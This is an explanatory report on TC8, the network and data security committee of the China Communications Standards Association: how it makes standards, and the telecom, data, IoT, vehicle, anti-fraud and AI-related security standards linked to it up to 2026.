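# TC8, the network and data security committee of the China Communications Standards Association, and its AI security standards

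## What TC8 is and how its standards are made

TC8 is the technical committee for network and data security of the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA). CCSA is the membership body in which Chinese telecom operators, equipment makers, internet companies and research institutes draft the country's communications standards. A standard is a numbered document that sets out technical requirements or test methods, such as what a web application firewall must be able to do or what format companies should use to describe a malicious program. TC8 writes standards for securing networks, the data in them and, more recently, artificial intelligence, but most of them must be issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms.

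### The association and the ministry

CCSA was founded on 18 December 2002 with the approval of the Ministry of Information Industry, MIIT's predecessor, and the consent of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which oversees national standards. CCSA's annual report for 2014 (*2014年协会年度报告*, 2015) describes the association as the main platform for national and industry standards in its field, working under government guidance. Of its 380 members and observers at the time, 74 per cent were equipment makers, 10 per cent research institutes, 6 per cent internet and information service providers, 5 per cent universities, 3 per cent operators and 2 per cent design institutes. The operators matter more than their share suggests, because three big groups carry most of the country's traffic.

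One member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a research institute under MIIT. *Trends in Standardization Activities in China* (2015), an article from the Beijing office of the Japanese operator NTT, describes CAICT as central to CCSA's work, supporting government policy, taking part in the technical committees, and selling consulting and certification on standards. CAICT can therefore help write a requirement and later test a product against it. It was also to house the secretariat of the separate AI standards committee that MIIT proposed in July 2024, according to a CCSA newsletter.

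Ministry officials attend CCSA meetings of all sizes. At the association's annual meeting on 22 January 2026, MIIT's vice minister Ke Jixin urged members to use standards to lead innovation and upgrade industry, according to SESEC (2026), a European office that follows Chinese standardisation. Xi Guohua, a former vice minister, spoke as chair of CCSA's strategic guidance committee. CCSA's secretary-general, Dai Xiaohui, has very probably worked at MIIT himself. CCSA's annual report for 2011 (*2011年度报告*) names a Dai Xiaohui from the ministry's science and technology department as a speaker at a signing ceremony.

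### Founding, name and the word *anquan*

TC8's founding date is less certain. CCSA slides from about 2005 show nine technical committees and describe the one on the electromagnetic environment, later TC9, as new. If CCSA numbered its committees in the order it founded them, it founded TC8 between December 2002 and about 2005.

TC8 was called the committee for network and *information* security for at least its first decade, and CCSA still used that name in the annual report of May 2015. By January 2025 TC8 was called the committee for network and *data* security, according to CCSA's February 2025 newsletter. Neither document explains the change or gives a more exact date for it.

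Chinese law partly explains what the new word adds. Hong Yanqing's (2023) slides, *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展*, put the statutory definitions side by side. Network security, under the Cybersecurity Law, means protecting a network against attack, intrusion, interference, damage, unlawful use and accidents, and keeping the data in it intact, confidential and available. Data security, under the Data Security Law, means keeping data effectively protected and lawfully used. The second definition adds the lawful use of data, so a company can keep every intruder out of its database and still fail at data security if it uses the contents in a way the law forbids.

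TC8 was already working on data before it changed its name, and the new name probably reflected that work. CCSA's priorities in network and information security for 2014 included the security of operators' big-data applications. In April 2020 a draft guideline on data security standards for telecoms and the internet, available in translation from DigiChina (2020), described data as a fundamental strategic resource of the nation.

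Both names contain *anquan*, which covers both security against an attacker and safety from harm of any origin. The statutory definition of network security also covers both, since it includes accidents as well as attacks. CCSA's own translators have been inconsistent. Slides from about 2005 mention a "3G Secrecy and Safety Working Group" where an English speaker would expect "security". TC9 also has *anquan* in its title, but there it refers to protection against lightning and electromagnetic radiation, so "safety" is right. For TC8's older work "security" is nearly always the better translation, but the choice is harder for AI. A standard for the *anquan* of a large model (the usual Chinese term for a large pre-trained system such as a language model) may concern attempts to steal the model by copying it, harmful answers it gives to ordinary users, or both, and readers can only tell which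 from the body of the standard.

### Groups and leadership

CCSA's newsletter for December 2025 gives TC8's structure as of its 33rd plenary, which met in Suzhou on 21–24 November 2025. The committee had these parts:

- WG1, security foundations and industry support
- WG2, network security
- WG3, data security
- WG4, emerging technologies and the security of services, with subgroups on "Shield Cube" (盾立方) and on zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the network
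- WG5, prevention of telecom fraud
- TF1, a task force on cyberspace security simulation
- TF2, a task force on connected vehicles

The chart of committees in CCSA's 2014 report leaves out TC8's working groups, so a full comparison with the 2025 list isn't possible, but some changes can be dated. TC8 set up a subgroup on cloud security in 2011, and no group of that name remains on the 2025 list. WG5 celebrated its third anniversary in January 2025, so it started around the beginning of 2022. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and CAICT proposed the zero-trust subgroup at the 32nd plenary, in Harbin on 9 July 2025, and the plenary agreed, according to CCSA's newsletter for August 2025. CCSA's security priorities for 2014 were mobile apps, domain name servers, converged networks, malware, the reporting of security incidents, operators' big data and the internet of things, and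 did not include fraud or vehicles.

The chair is Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a former president of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Fang has held the post for some time. An undated University of Macau profile (*講者簡介 Speaker Profile*) lists Fang as chair of the committee under its old name, though it gets the association's name wrong. Two vice-chairs spoke at the Suzhou meeting. Liu Ziqian, who spoke about AI security, works for Tianyi Security Technology, the China Telecom company that hosted the meeting. Feng Yunbo is Huawei's chief technology officer for network security and privacy protection in China. Both vice-chairs therefore work for the kinds of company the committee writes requirements for, one for an operator's subsidiary and the other for an equipment maker. This is normal in industrial standardisation, and it is a reason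 to read the standards as agreements among the firms concerned as well as policy.

### From proposal to publication

A standard begins when a member proposes it. Members have filed proposals through CCSA's website since 2011. A working group or the plenary then decides whether to support the project (project approval is called *lixiang* in Chinese). For an industry standard, the committee's support is only a recommendation, and CCSA must still coordinate the proposals from its various committees. On 9 March 2011, for instance, the committees' chairs and group leaders met to review that year's first batch, and the head of the standards division in MIIT's science and technology department spoke. MIIT adds the projects it accepts to its plan and gives each a number. A project on signalling gateways for private 5G networks, for example, is numbered 2024-0822T-YD, in which YD stands for the communications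 industry.

Member companies and institutes then write the text, which goes through a draft for comment, a draft for review and a draft for submission. At a TF2 meeting in Beijing on 2–3 January 2025, 58 people from 35 organisations considered twelve projects. The organisations included carmakers, vehicle platforms, operators, security firms and research institutes. Three of the projects were national standards, six were industry standards at the comment stage and three were industry standards at the review stage. Participants passed all three review drafts and moved the six comment-stage standards forward.

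Firms that do not take part in drafting a standard can sometimes comment on it. In June 2024, two working groups of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China objected to inconsistencies and unclear guidelines in a CCSA draft on data security in industrial enterprises, according to the Chamber's *Information and Communication Technology Working Group and Cybersecurity Sub-Working Group Submitted Comments* (2024). The notice does not identify the CCSA committee that wrote the draft.

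The submitted text goes to MIIT, which invites a last round of public comment before approving it. On 11 August 2026 the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported that MIIT had invited comment on 50 finished communications standards, in *工信部公开征求《面向车路协同的车云通信安全技术要求》等50项通信行业标准报批意见* (2026). The standard in the headline sets security requirements for communication between vehicles and the cloud. It is very likely one of the three that TF2 passed in January 2025, although its title then had "interconnection" in place of "communication". If so, the ministry's call for comment came nineteen months after the committee's review, and the standard was still unpublished.

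MIIT ends the process with an announcement that gives the standard its number. The ministry has also been responsible for publicising telecoms standards and seeing that companies apply them, and the People's Posts and Telecommunications Publishing House printed the texts, at least as of CCSA's 2004 slides. In 2014 CCSA completed 388 national and industry standards, while SAC and MIIT issued 168. Some of those 168 may well have been completed in earlier years, so the figures do not show what share of finished drafts is issued, but they do suggest that some wait to be issued.

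More than 250 delegates attended the 2025 plenary in Suzhou. The groups reviewed over a hundred drafts, passed more than 30 project applications and moved nearly 20 standards to submission. That is about as many standards as TC8 brought to submission or beyond in all of 2011, when it recorded 18 industry and national standards. The Suzhou figures are CCSA's own round numbers and come without a list of titles. This report has no comparable figures for a 2026 plenary.

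### Industry, association and national standards

Most of TC8's documented output is industry standards, which MIIT issues with the prefix YD/T. The T marks them as recommended. For 2025, MIIT planned more than 1,800 industry standards across all the sectors it oversees, according to a CCSA newsletter from that year.

CCSA issues voluntary association standards (T/CCSA) in its own name. They were preceded by technical reports, which the ministry allowed CCSA to publish from 2005 for technologies that the market wanted but that had not yet matured. According to CCSA slides from 2015, the association's Technical Management Committee then approved such reports. Association standards were long a small part of CCSA's work, and the 2014 total was 17, compared with 379 industry standards. Because the process for making them ends inside the association, they are clearly useful for subjects that change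 quickly.

National standards apply to the whole country and are either mandatory (GB) or recommended (GB/T). Those on communications go through a national committee, TC485, whose chair, Wen Ku, also chairs CCSA. SESEC's *SAC/TC485(Communication) Hosted First Working Meeting in 2026* (2026) reports that TC485 members approved 14 draft national standards on 17 June 2026, covering components, cables, mobile communication clusters and electromagnetic protection. TC8's groups also draft national standards, as TF2's three projects show. But cybersecurity has its own national committee, TC260. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) lists its working groups on communication, data and AI security.

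Of these, only a mandatory national standard is binding by itself, but a recommended standard can become hard to refuse once someone with power over a company starts to use it. At WG5's anniversary meeting in Kunming on 7 January 2025, for example, officials from MIIT's cybersecurity bureau and the Ministry of Public Security's criminal investigation bureau attended the launch of ten anti-fraud standards, and the police asked for stronger implementation. An operator that answers to those officials for fraud on its network is unlikely to treat the standards as optional.

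Testing has a similar effect. In November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026) published draft rules for a cybersecurity label on consumer smart locks. The label is voluntary, but a manufacturer that wants it must have its lock tested against a named document of security requirements. For the top grade, three stars, it must also hire an outside laboratory to try to break in. CCSA runs a milder scheme for databases, in which it authorises CAICT to check products against its standards. In the first half of 2025, 20 products from 16 companies passed. TC8 did not write the requirements in either case, but any standard it writes could be used for testing in the same way.

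Buyers can also make a standard binding by putting it into a tender or contract, but the evidence for this is weaker. CCSA claimed in its 2014 report that several operators around the world had drawn on its antenna tests for 4G phones in their own company standards, which a supplier would presumably have to meet. This example doesn't show a tender citing a TC8 standard by number.

### Tracing a standard to TC8

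Anyone can read CCSA's newsletters and annual reports and MIIT's announcements, but CCSA handles working papers through an online system built for its members. This makes it hard to establish that a given standard came from TC8. A ministry annex of 140 communications standards numbered in 2024, *140项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*, lists each standard's number, title and summary, any standard it replaces and any international standard it adopts, but not the committee that produced it. The preface of a standard names a responsible body (*guikou*), but for communications standards that is normally CCSA as a whole.

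A title about security doesn't necessarily mean that TC8 wrote the standard, because other committees also work on security. The wireless committee, TC5, had its own security group by about 2005. YD/T 4956-2024, a more recent standard, sets security requirements for the core of 5G networks that companies share with an operator. Its subject suggests it may be TC8's work, but CCSA's newsletter names only the association, not a committee.

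The best evidence that a standard came from TC8 is a list that CCSA arranged by committee. The 2011 annual report has one, with thirteen published standards under TC8, numbered consecutively from YD/T 2382-2011 to YD/T 2394-2011. Without such a list, the next best evidence is a newsletter that places a draft at a TC8 meeting, together with a later ministry notice under the same or nearly the same title. The evidence for the vehicle-to-cloud standard is of this second kind, so its attribution to TC8 is probable, with a little room for error.

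## Telecom, internet and data security standards, from the founding to 2026

The earliest standards that certainly came from TC8 are the thirteen in CCSA's list for 2011. One of them, YD/T 2387-2011, sets requirements for systems that monitor network security. According to a ministry list of 2023 standards, *174项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*, the 2023 edition that replaced it is intended mainly for emergency response teams that deal with attacks on computer networks. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of the Online Data Security Standards System* (2020) counted two others from the 2011 list as data security standards: YD/T 2390-2011, on encrypting solid-state drives, and YD/T 2393-2011, on exchanging data with a third party for disaster recovery.

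There is less evidence after 2011 of which standards came from TC8. CCSA's newsletters link a few titles to TC8 directly, but for most of the others, attribution depends on how well the standard's subject fits one of TC8's working groups.

### Graded protection for networks

MIIT's rules on protecting communication networks took effect in March 2010. They require an operator to divide its network into units and give each one a level from one to five, based on how seriously damage to the unit would harm national security, the economy, public order or the public interest. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, made graded protection a duty for network operators in general.

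Once the operator knows the level, it looks up the protection requirements for that type of system, which list the controls required at that level for each layer. YD/T 4323-2023, for platforms that manage internet-of-things devices, has seven layers: business data, services and applications, the network, equipment and system software, connected terminals, physical security, and management. YD/T 4324-2023, for platforms that manage drones, has five. Both include physical security and management because good software does little to stop an intruder in the machine room or a former employee whose password still works.

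Some types of system have a second standard for testing. Public clouds, for example, have YD/T 3157-2016 for requirements and YD/T 3158-2016 for inspection. YD/T 4998-2024 is also a testing standard, for the core of standalone 5G networks. The core is the part of a mobile network that checks subscribers' identities, sets up connections and passes traffic on to the internet. A standalone network has its own 5G core, whereas many early 5G services ran on a 4G core.

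YD/T 4998-2024 divides the tests into six areas. The ministry's summary in *140项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* names the areas but gives no individual tests or pass marks, so the examples here are typical ones. The physical environment covers the machine rooms, with their power, cooling and locks. Network security covers how the operator separates the parts of the core and filters the traffic between them. Equipment means the servers and switches, while software and service systems are the programs that run on them and perform most of a 5G core's functions. Data security would include subscribers' records and the keys that identify their SIM cards. Management covers staff, access rights and procedures. The standard applies to cores that an operator builds and runs alone or with a third party. TC8 probably wrote it, because its subject fits the committee's network security group, WG2.

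Related work on 5G has had some influence abroad. When a company has its own 5G network, the telecom operator may place some core network equipment on the company's premises, where an attacker could use that equipment to reach the operator's main network. YD/T 4956-2024 sets requirements for this arrangement. In November 2024, China Telecom, ZTE and other companies, including Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson, proposed a standard on the same problem to 3GPP, the international body that writes specifications for mobile networks. 3GPP approved the project in December, according to a CCSA account written by a China Telecom employee, which gives the Chinese standards much of the credit.

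### Data

Rules on telecom and internet users' personal information came into force in 2013. YD/T 2781-2014 then defined and classified this information, and YD/T 2782-2014 graded it. Later standards each covered one kind of service: online shopping and app stores in 2016, and instant messaging in 2018.

With its 2020 draft guide, the ministry tried to organize this work. It based the plan on the Cybersecurity Law, the 2013 rules and a decision of the national legislature on protecting online information. The draft set targets of more than 20 industry standards on data security by 2021 and more than 50 by 2023. MIIT issued a final version in December 2020.

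The draft sorts standards into four categories. Basic standards define terms and explain how to classify and grade data. Technical standards cover the collection, transmission, storage, processing, exchange and deletion of data. Management standards cover matters such as risk assessment, emergency response and certification. The fourth category applies the other three to particular fields, including 5G, vehicles, cloud computing and AI.

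The guide's annex lists 120 standards and projects, 76 under CCSA and 44 under TC260, the national cybersecurity committee. It doesn't name the CCSA committee responsible for each of the 76. It lists nothing under deletion, although the guide's plan calls for standards on erasing data beyond recovery.

Three projects in the annex, still drafts in April 2020, very probably became the core of the present system. They covered general data security requirements, identifying important data and assessing data security. MIIT issued them in 2020 and 2021 as YD/T 3802, YD/T 3867 and YD/T 3956, and has since revised all three. The revisions came after the Data Security Law of 2021 and MIIT's own data rules, in force since January 2023, which sort data into general, important and core. The guide had already defined important data as data that isn't a state secret but is closely connected with national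 security, economic development or the public interest. For example, detailed plans of an operator's backbone network might qualify.

A telecom company would use the revised standards in sequence. It starts with YD/T 3867-2024, which gives the principles and method for identifying important data. It can then identify core data with the help of other policy documents, as *21项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2025) explains. Next, the company applies YD/T 3802-2025, on graded protection. This standard covers who is responsible for data, how the company classifies and grades it, and who has permission to use it. It also sets requirements for each stage of the data's life cycle. Finally, the company uses YD/T 3956-2024 to assess the remaining risks. That standard is for companies that hold important or core data, but others may use it as a reference.

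The 2025 edition of YD/T 3802 also has a new title. It sets requirements for "graded protection" of data in the telecom field, whereas the 2020 edition set "general requirements" for data security in telecom networks and the internet. Operators already used graded protection for their networks, and the standard now sets out a closely similar method for data. It excludes military and government data and state secrets, according to *23项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*.

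All three standards fit the remit of TC8's data security group, WG3. Several narrower standards from 2024 also fit, such as YD/T 4986-2024, which covers how to check whether an operator has masked sensitive data well enough for a given use. Others from that year, on federated learning, watermarking and altered images, are closer to AI.

### The internet of things

In January 2021 MIIT published a draft guide to security standards for the internet of things, *物联网基础安全标准体系建设指南* (2021). MIIT planned to have at least 10 important industry standards by 2022 and at least 30 by 2025. The guide groups the standards into five classes: overall requirements, terminals (the connected devices), gateways (which link devices to the network), platforms (which manage them) and security management.

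The guide's annex makes it possible to follow a few projects from plan to publication. Three had not yet received project approval in January 2021, and their titles match standards that MIIT numbered in 2024:

- YD/T 6038-2024 grades the platforms that manage devices and sets requirements for each grade, including protection of personal information, secure access and network security.
- YD/T 6039-2024 explains how to assess a platform against each grade.
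- YD/T 6040-2024 does the same for the smart gateways that broadband customers use. Authorities may also use it when they inspect gateways for graded protection.

These three took about three years or more to get from the plan to a number. But the annex also listed work already under way, including the seven-layer standard, YD/T 4323-2023, which had a project number from 2019.

Some later standards, such as YD/T 6030-2024 and YD/T 6031-2024 on platforms that manage gateways, do not appear in the plan's annex. YD/T 6030 sets requirements under ten headings, from the physical environment to day-to-day operation, and YD/T 6031 explains how to assess them. GB/T 22239-2019, the national baseline for graded protection, uses the same ten headings, so a company that already follows it would find the structure familiar.

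The evidence that TC8 wrote these standards is weaker than for those on vehicles or fraud. Other CCSA committees also work on connected devices and home gateways, and the guide's annex does not name any committee.

### Vehicles

In 2022, MIIT issued a guide for connected vehicles that set targets of more than 50 security standards by the end of 2023 and more than 100 by 2025. TC8's link to this work is much clearer, because CCSA's newsletters describe what its vehicle task force, TF2, discussed.

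In January 2025 TF2 passed a draft on identifying important data on vehicle platforms, the online services behind connected cars. MIIT issued a standard under the same title that year as YD/T 6617-2025. It sets out how a platform should classify its data and decide which data is important, much as YD/T 3867 does for telecom companies. YD/T 6617 went from task force review to issue much faster than the vehicle-to-cloud standard did.

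TF2 met again on 24–25 February and 12 March 2025, with more than 80 delegates over the two meetings. According to CCSA, three national standards passed a preliminary review and went to the members of TC485, the national committee for communications. They cover security management interfaces, the protection of vehicle platforms, and the software updates that manufacturers send to cars over the air, where a forged update could affect many cars at once.

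TF2 also passed two industry standards, one on platforms that monitor the use of cryptography in connected vehicles and one on analysing encrypted traffic. Projects still in progress included rules for sending vehicle data abroad, a function for turning data collection off, and data protection on vehicle platforms. TF2 had already passed a draft on the last of these subjects in January. If this was the same project, the group continued working on it after it passed review.

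MIIT had already assigned numbers to several vehicle standards in 2024. One of them, YD/T 6014-2024, covers the cryptography that cars and roadside equipment use when they communicate directly. It requires protection against replay attacks, in which an attacker records a genuine message, such as an obstacle warning, and resends it when it is no longer true. TF2 is the most likely author, but the newsletters do not mention this title.

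### Fraud

TC8's fraud group, WG5, began work nearly a year before the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law took effect in December 2022. The law gives operators and internet companies duties to prevent fraud. Two of the first standards, YD/T 4328-2023 and YD/T 4329-2023, give indicators for judging how well these companies deal with fraud. A third, YD/T 4330-2023, describes the features by which they can recognise phone numbers, accounts and other resources that fraudsters use.

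Five standards from 2024 are more practical:

- YD/T 6025-2024 sets out what a smartphone should do about fraudulent calls, text messages, web pages and apps.
- YD/T 6026-2024 helps short-video platforms identify users whom fraudsters could easily deceive, and warn them.
- YD/T 6027-2024 tells companies how to receive and handle reports of fraud.
- YD/T 6028-2024 covers how internet companies check suspicious accounts and act against them.
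- YD/T 6029-2024 explains how companies share information about resources used in fraud, with a separate procedure for each type.

If a user reports a scam call, the company that receives the report could record it in the fields that YD/T 6027 defines and share the number under YD/T 6029. A phone built to YD/T 6025 could then warn its owner when that number calls. A mistaken report would spread the same way. YD/T 6027 and YD/T 6028 both require a way for people to seek redress after a company has acted against a number or account.

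Under YD/T 6026, a platform looks at users' fixed characteristics and their behavior in particular situations to find those who are easily deceived. This protection requires the platform to know quite a lot about its users, and a list of likely victims would be valuable to a fraudster.

YD/T 6029 has the clearest link to WG5 of the five standards, because CCSA's account of the ten standards launched at WG5's anniversary meeting gives only its title. YD/T 6025 to YD/T 6028 very likely came from WG5 too, given their subjects and consecutive numbers. Ant, Kuaishou, Tencent and the big three operators spoke at the meeting about developing and using the standards. Kuaishou runs one of China's largest short-video platforms, so YD/T 6026 applies directly to its business.

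### Simulated attacks, zero trust and "Shield Cube"

China Unicom and China Telecom support *Guidelines of developing of cybersecurity simulation platform based on cloud computing*, a project at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. One reason it gives for simulating attacks is that continuous penetration tests on working systems can damage equipment and bring the systems down.

Nine Chinese standards from 2024 (YD/T 4983, YD/T 4992 and YD/T 6001 to YD/T 6007) describe how to build and use such simulations. YD/T 4983 standardizes how to find and describe the machines and other assets in a simulated network. YD/T 6005 and YD/T 6006 cover simulating network activity, without which an attack would stand out far more than in real life. YD/T 6001 sets out how to test a system or security product with a model of attackers' tactics and techniques. Others cover grading the simulation platforms,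 connecting them to one another and linking in simulated power systems. The series shares its name with TF1, TC8's task force on cyberspace security simulation, which is good evidence that it came from TF1, though no newsletter confirms this.

Standards on zero trust existed before a group was set up for it. YD/T 4598.5-2024 belongs to a series on zero trust in cloud computing and sets requirements for services that protect a company's online business. YD/T 6097-2024 covers the software-defined perimeter, a related design that keeps a system hidden from users until they have proved who they are. MIIT's list does not show which committee wrote either standard.

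TC8 approved the zero-trust subgroup in July 2025, partly to bring such work together. CCSA called it the first standards group in China devoted to zero trust. Its tasks are to look for gaps, revise old standards and propose new ones on basic concepts, technology, management and use in particular industries. It also plans to trial the standards and cooperate with TC260 and international bodies. CCSA attributed the decision to the spread of new technology such as the internet of things, and did not cite a law or ministry plan.

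"Shield Cube", the other subgroup of WG4, held its own session at the Suzhou plenary in November 2025. CCSA gave the subgroup's name but not its task, its members or any standard it was working on. WG4 probably set up Shield Cube before the zero-trust group, since Shield Cube is numbered SWG1 and the zero-trust group SWG2.

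## AI and large-model security standards up to 2026

None of TC8's groups had AI in its name in November 2025. WG4 is the obvious group to handle AI because it covers emerging technologies and the security of services. CCSA's accounts of TC8's meetings in January, July and November 2025 do not name any standard on large models. The project they mention that is closest to AI is on automated driving.

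This is only weak evidence that TC8 has no large-model standards. CCSA gave no titles for the new projects and drafts that the Suzhou plenary moved forward. A committee vice-chair also spoke there about AI security and standards, and at least one of the new projects probably concerns AI.

The ministry's plans name CCSA as the responsible body but don't show which committee is in charge of a standard. Drafting can also be well advanced before a plan is final. In December 2024, MIIT's *2024年第十四批行业标准制修订计划* (2024), a draft plan open for comment, still listed the guide to important data on vehicle platforms as a proposed project, with CAICT and eight other drafters, including BYD and Xiaomi. TF2 passed the review draft the following month. An AI standard could likewise be nearly finished before it appears in a final plan.

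The standards and projects closest to TC8's work on AI are these:

| Kind | Item | Subject | Status | Link to TC8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and data | YD/T 4987-2024 | Federated learning | Numbered | Plausible, WG3 |
| Models and data | YD/T 4984-2024 | Robustness of watermarks | Numbered | Plausible, WG3 |
| Models and data | YD/T 7117-2026 | Security of federated learning | Numbered | Unlikely |
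| Models and data | YD/T 7114-2026 | Data platforms for large models | Numbered | Unlikely |
| Security tools | YD/T 4985-2024 | Detecting altered images | Numbered | Plausible, WG3 |
| Security tools | YD/T 6002-2024 | Knowledge graphs for simulated attacks | Numbered | Probable, TF1 |
| AI services | YD/T 4994-2024 | Personal information in AI apps on phones | Numbered | Uncertain |
| AI services | No number known | Network security of automated driving systems | Comment draft, January 2025 | Certain, TF2 |

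Four of these, YD/T 4984, 4985, 4987 and 4994, come from the ministry's 2024 list, *140项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*. They are among the first 64 entries, nearly all of which concern security. These entries also include the fraud standard launched at WG5's anniversary meeting and the series on simulated attacks, so the position of the four is consistent with their being TC8 standards. It doesn't prove it, because the same entries include tests for broadband gateways and security requirements for 5G network slices, which other CCSA committees also work on.

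The titles give slightly more evidence of which committee wrote each standard. Those of YD/T 4984, 4985 and 4987 begin with "telecom networks and the internet", as did the title of the 2020 edition of YD/T 3802, the general data security standard that fits WG3. The title of YD/T 4994 doesn't begin that way, and a committee that works on phones could just as well have written that standard.

### Models and the data behind them

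Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. A coordinator sends each organisation the current model. Each trains it on its own records and sends back the changed parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The coordinator averages them into a new model and repeats the process.

The usual average gives more weight to whoever has more data. With two participants it is

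w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are their values for a parameter and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of records they hold. Suppose two operators want a shared model for spotting fraudulent calls. The first has three million records and arrives at 0.2 for some parameter, and the second has one million and arrives at 0.6. The new value is 0.3, and neither operator has shown the other a single call record.

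YD/T 4987-2024 sets technical requirements and matching tests for such systems in telecoms and the internet. It applies to their design, development and evaluation. The ministry's summaries of this standard and the others here do not include the individual requirements or passing scores.

Some risks remain even when the records stay with each participant. The parameters a participant sends back can reveal something about its records, and a dishonest participant can send false ones. If the second operator in the example sent 6.0 instead of 0.6, the shared value would jump to 1.65. A common defence is to cap the values participants can send. With a cap of 1.0, the result would be 0.4, which is still wrong, but by much less.

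YD/T 7117-2026 deals more directly with the security of federated learning. It sets security requirements for federated learning protocols and applications and describes how to test them, according to *54项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*, the ministry's list of 54 standards from 2026. It came two years after YD/T 4987, which suggests that the earlier standard did not fully cover this. Two companion standards on the list cover federated learning between devices, local servers and the cloud, and ways to make different companies' software work together.

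TC8 probably did not write YD/T 7117. Its title begins with "artificial intelligence" and "key foundational technology", the same opening that MIIT uses for projects it gives to its own AI committee. MIIT's *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划* (2025), a draft plan from March of that year, assigns all 27 of its AI projects for the communications industry to that committee, and CAICT is among the drafters of every one. None of the project titles mentions security. The ministry's science and technology department oversees these projects, whereas its cybersecurity bureau oversees the vehicle data guide that TF2 reviewed.

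YD/T 7114-2026 has the same kind of title, so it too is unlikely to be TC8's, but it deals with large models more directly than the other standards here. It covers platforms that prepare data for these models, with requirements for bringing data in, processing it, managing it, supplying it for use, and security.

An operator might use such a platform to train a customer-service model on transcripts of past calls. It would import the transcripts, remove duplicates, track versions and pass the result to the training team. The security part would plausibly require the operator to limit who can open the transcripts, mask names and phone numbers, and log changes. Masking matters because a model can repeat parts of its training data to strangers. The log would help the operator find false transcripts that someone had slipped in, such as ones that teach the model to send customers to a fraudulent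 payment page.

Security is therefore one part of a broader AI standard in this case, as it is in some of the ministry's 2025 standards. *120项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* has no standard devoted to AI security, but YD/T 6487-2025, on companies that produce and label training data, includes security among the abilities it grades. YD/T 6488-2025, on services that read text from images, also has security requirements. Other committees may be writing much of the industry's AI security rules into broader standards like these, which a search for "security" in titles would miss.

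YD/T 4984-2024 describes how to test whether a digital watermark survives changes to the file that contains it. Watermarks protect data more than models. A company can hide one in an image, recording or document to trace a leaked copy to the person who received it. In a typical test, the tester embeds a watermark, compresses or crops the file, tries to read the watermark again and counts the errors. If the tester correctly recovers 60 of a watermark's 64 bits, the error rate is 6.25 per cent.

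YD/T 4984 is best seen as a data security standard that has become more useful because of AI. The same test could apply to the hidden marks that some companies put in AI-generated pictures. But the ministry's summary of the standard does not mention AI, and the standard would make just as much sense if generative models did not exist.

### AI as a security tool

YD/T 4985-2024 sets requirements and tests for technology that detects altered images. An internet company might use a detector on photographs of identity cards, since a fraudster can open an account by putting a new face on someone else's card. Most modern detectors are trained models, so this is the clearest example on the 2024 list of AI being used for security. But its summary doesn't mention AI either, and the standard would presumably also cover detectors that use older statistical methods.

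A standard that sets a minimum only for the share of altered images caught can give a detector a good score even if more than half of its alarms are false. Suppose a company receives a million photographs, of which 1 per cent are altered. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the altered photographs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine ones would raise 9,500 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones.

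YD/T 6002-2024 is more likely to be TC8's work, because it belongs to the series on cyberspace security simulation and so probably came from TF1. It gives a framework for building knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, for example that a program has a flaw, that a known technique exploits the flaw, and that an update repairs it. The framework covers the data sources, the order of the work, and the tasks and methods at each stage.

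Someone running a simulated attack could query such a graph for techniques that would work against the machines in the exercise, and software could follow the links to plan the next step. Knowledge graphs are an older branch of AI than large models, and whether YD/T 6002 counts as an AI standard depends on how broadly the term is used. The same is true of YD/T 6026-2024, WG5's guide for short-video platforms. It includes methods for identifying easily deceived users, which a platform would very likely do with a trained model, but the ministry's summary does not mention AI.

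### Services that run on AI

Judging by its scope, YD/T 4994-2024 is the most comprehensive of the 2024 standards on an AI service. It covers personal information in AI applications on phones. It sets out basic principles, defines the roles and duties of the companies involved, and sorts the personal information that AI services use into types. For each type, it gives protection requirements and a way to evaluate whether an application meets them.

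For an app that groups a user's photographs by the faces in them, the first step would be to decide who is responsible for what, since the phone maker, the app's developer and the supplier of the face recognition model may be three different companies. The next would be to identify the information involved, including the photographs and the numerical description the model computes for each face. A requirement might be that the descriptions stay on the phone and that the app deletes them when the user turns the feature off. An evaluator could check this by recording the app's network traffic while it sorts the photographs, then searching the phone's storage after turning the feature off. The requirement and the check are illustrations, but the order of the steps follows the standard's scope.

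The main danger in this example is a leak or misuse of personal information. The evaluator would not need to check whether the model recognises faces accurately or equally well for everyone.

*34项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* lists two related standards from 2025. YD/T 6662-2025 covers user data in voice interaction on phones, from collection to deletion. YD/T 6659-2025 covers differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. In its standard mathematical form, adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε therefore gives stronger protection. YD/T 6659 grades the level of protection, quite possibly by ε. The ministry's list does not name the committee behind either standard.

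Task force TF2 has the only AI-related project that certainly belongs to TC8, a draft industry standard on the network security of automated driving systems in connected vehicles. According to CCSA, the task force discussed the draft in January 2025, when it was at the comment stage. CCSA did not give the draft's number, drafters or contents.

An automated driving system relies on trained models to recognise other vehicles, pedestrians and signs. An attacker might reach the system through the car's internet connection, or try to mislead its cameras with a doctored road sign. "Network security" in the title suggests that the standard covers the first kind of attack. If it covers only that, it would protect the computer that runs the models, as TC8's older standards protect other computers, and would not need to address the models themselves.

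### Liu Ziqian's layers

TC8 vice-chair Liu Ziqian gave the leadership's fullest public statement on AI in a talk at the Suzhou plenary in November 2025. Liu called 2025 the first year of AI use at scale and argued that AI security was no longer optional. In Liu's view, the risks had become more complex because AI services layer one technology on another.

Liu divided these services into five layers, using the industry's terms for what a customer can rent:

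- infrastructure, such as servers and AI chips
- platforms for developing software
- data
- models
- finished applications

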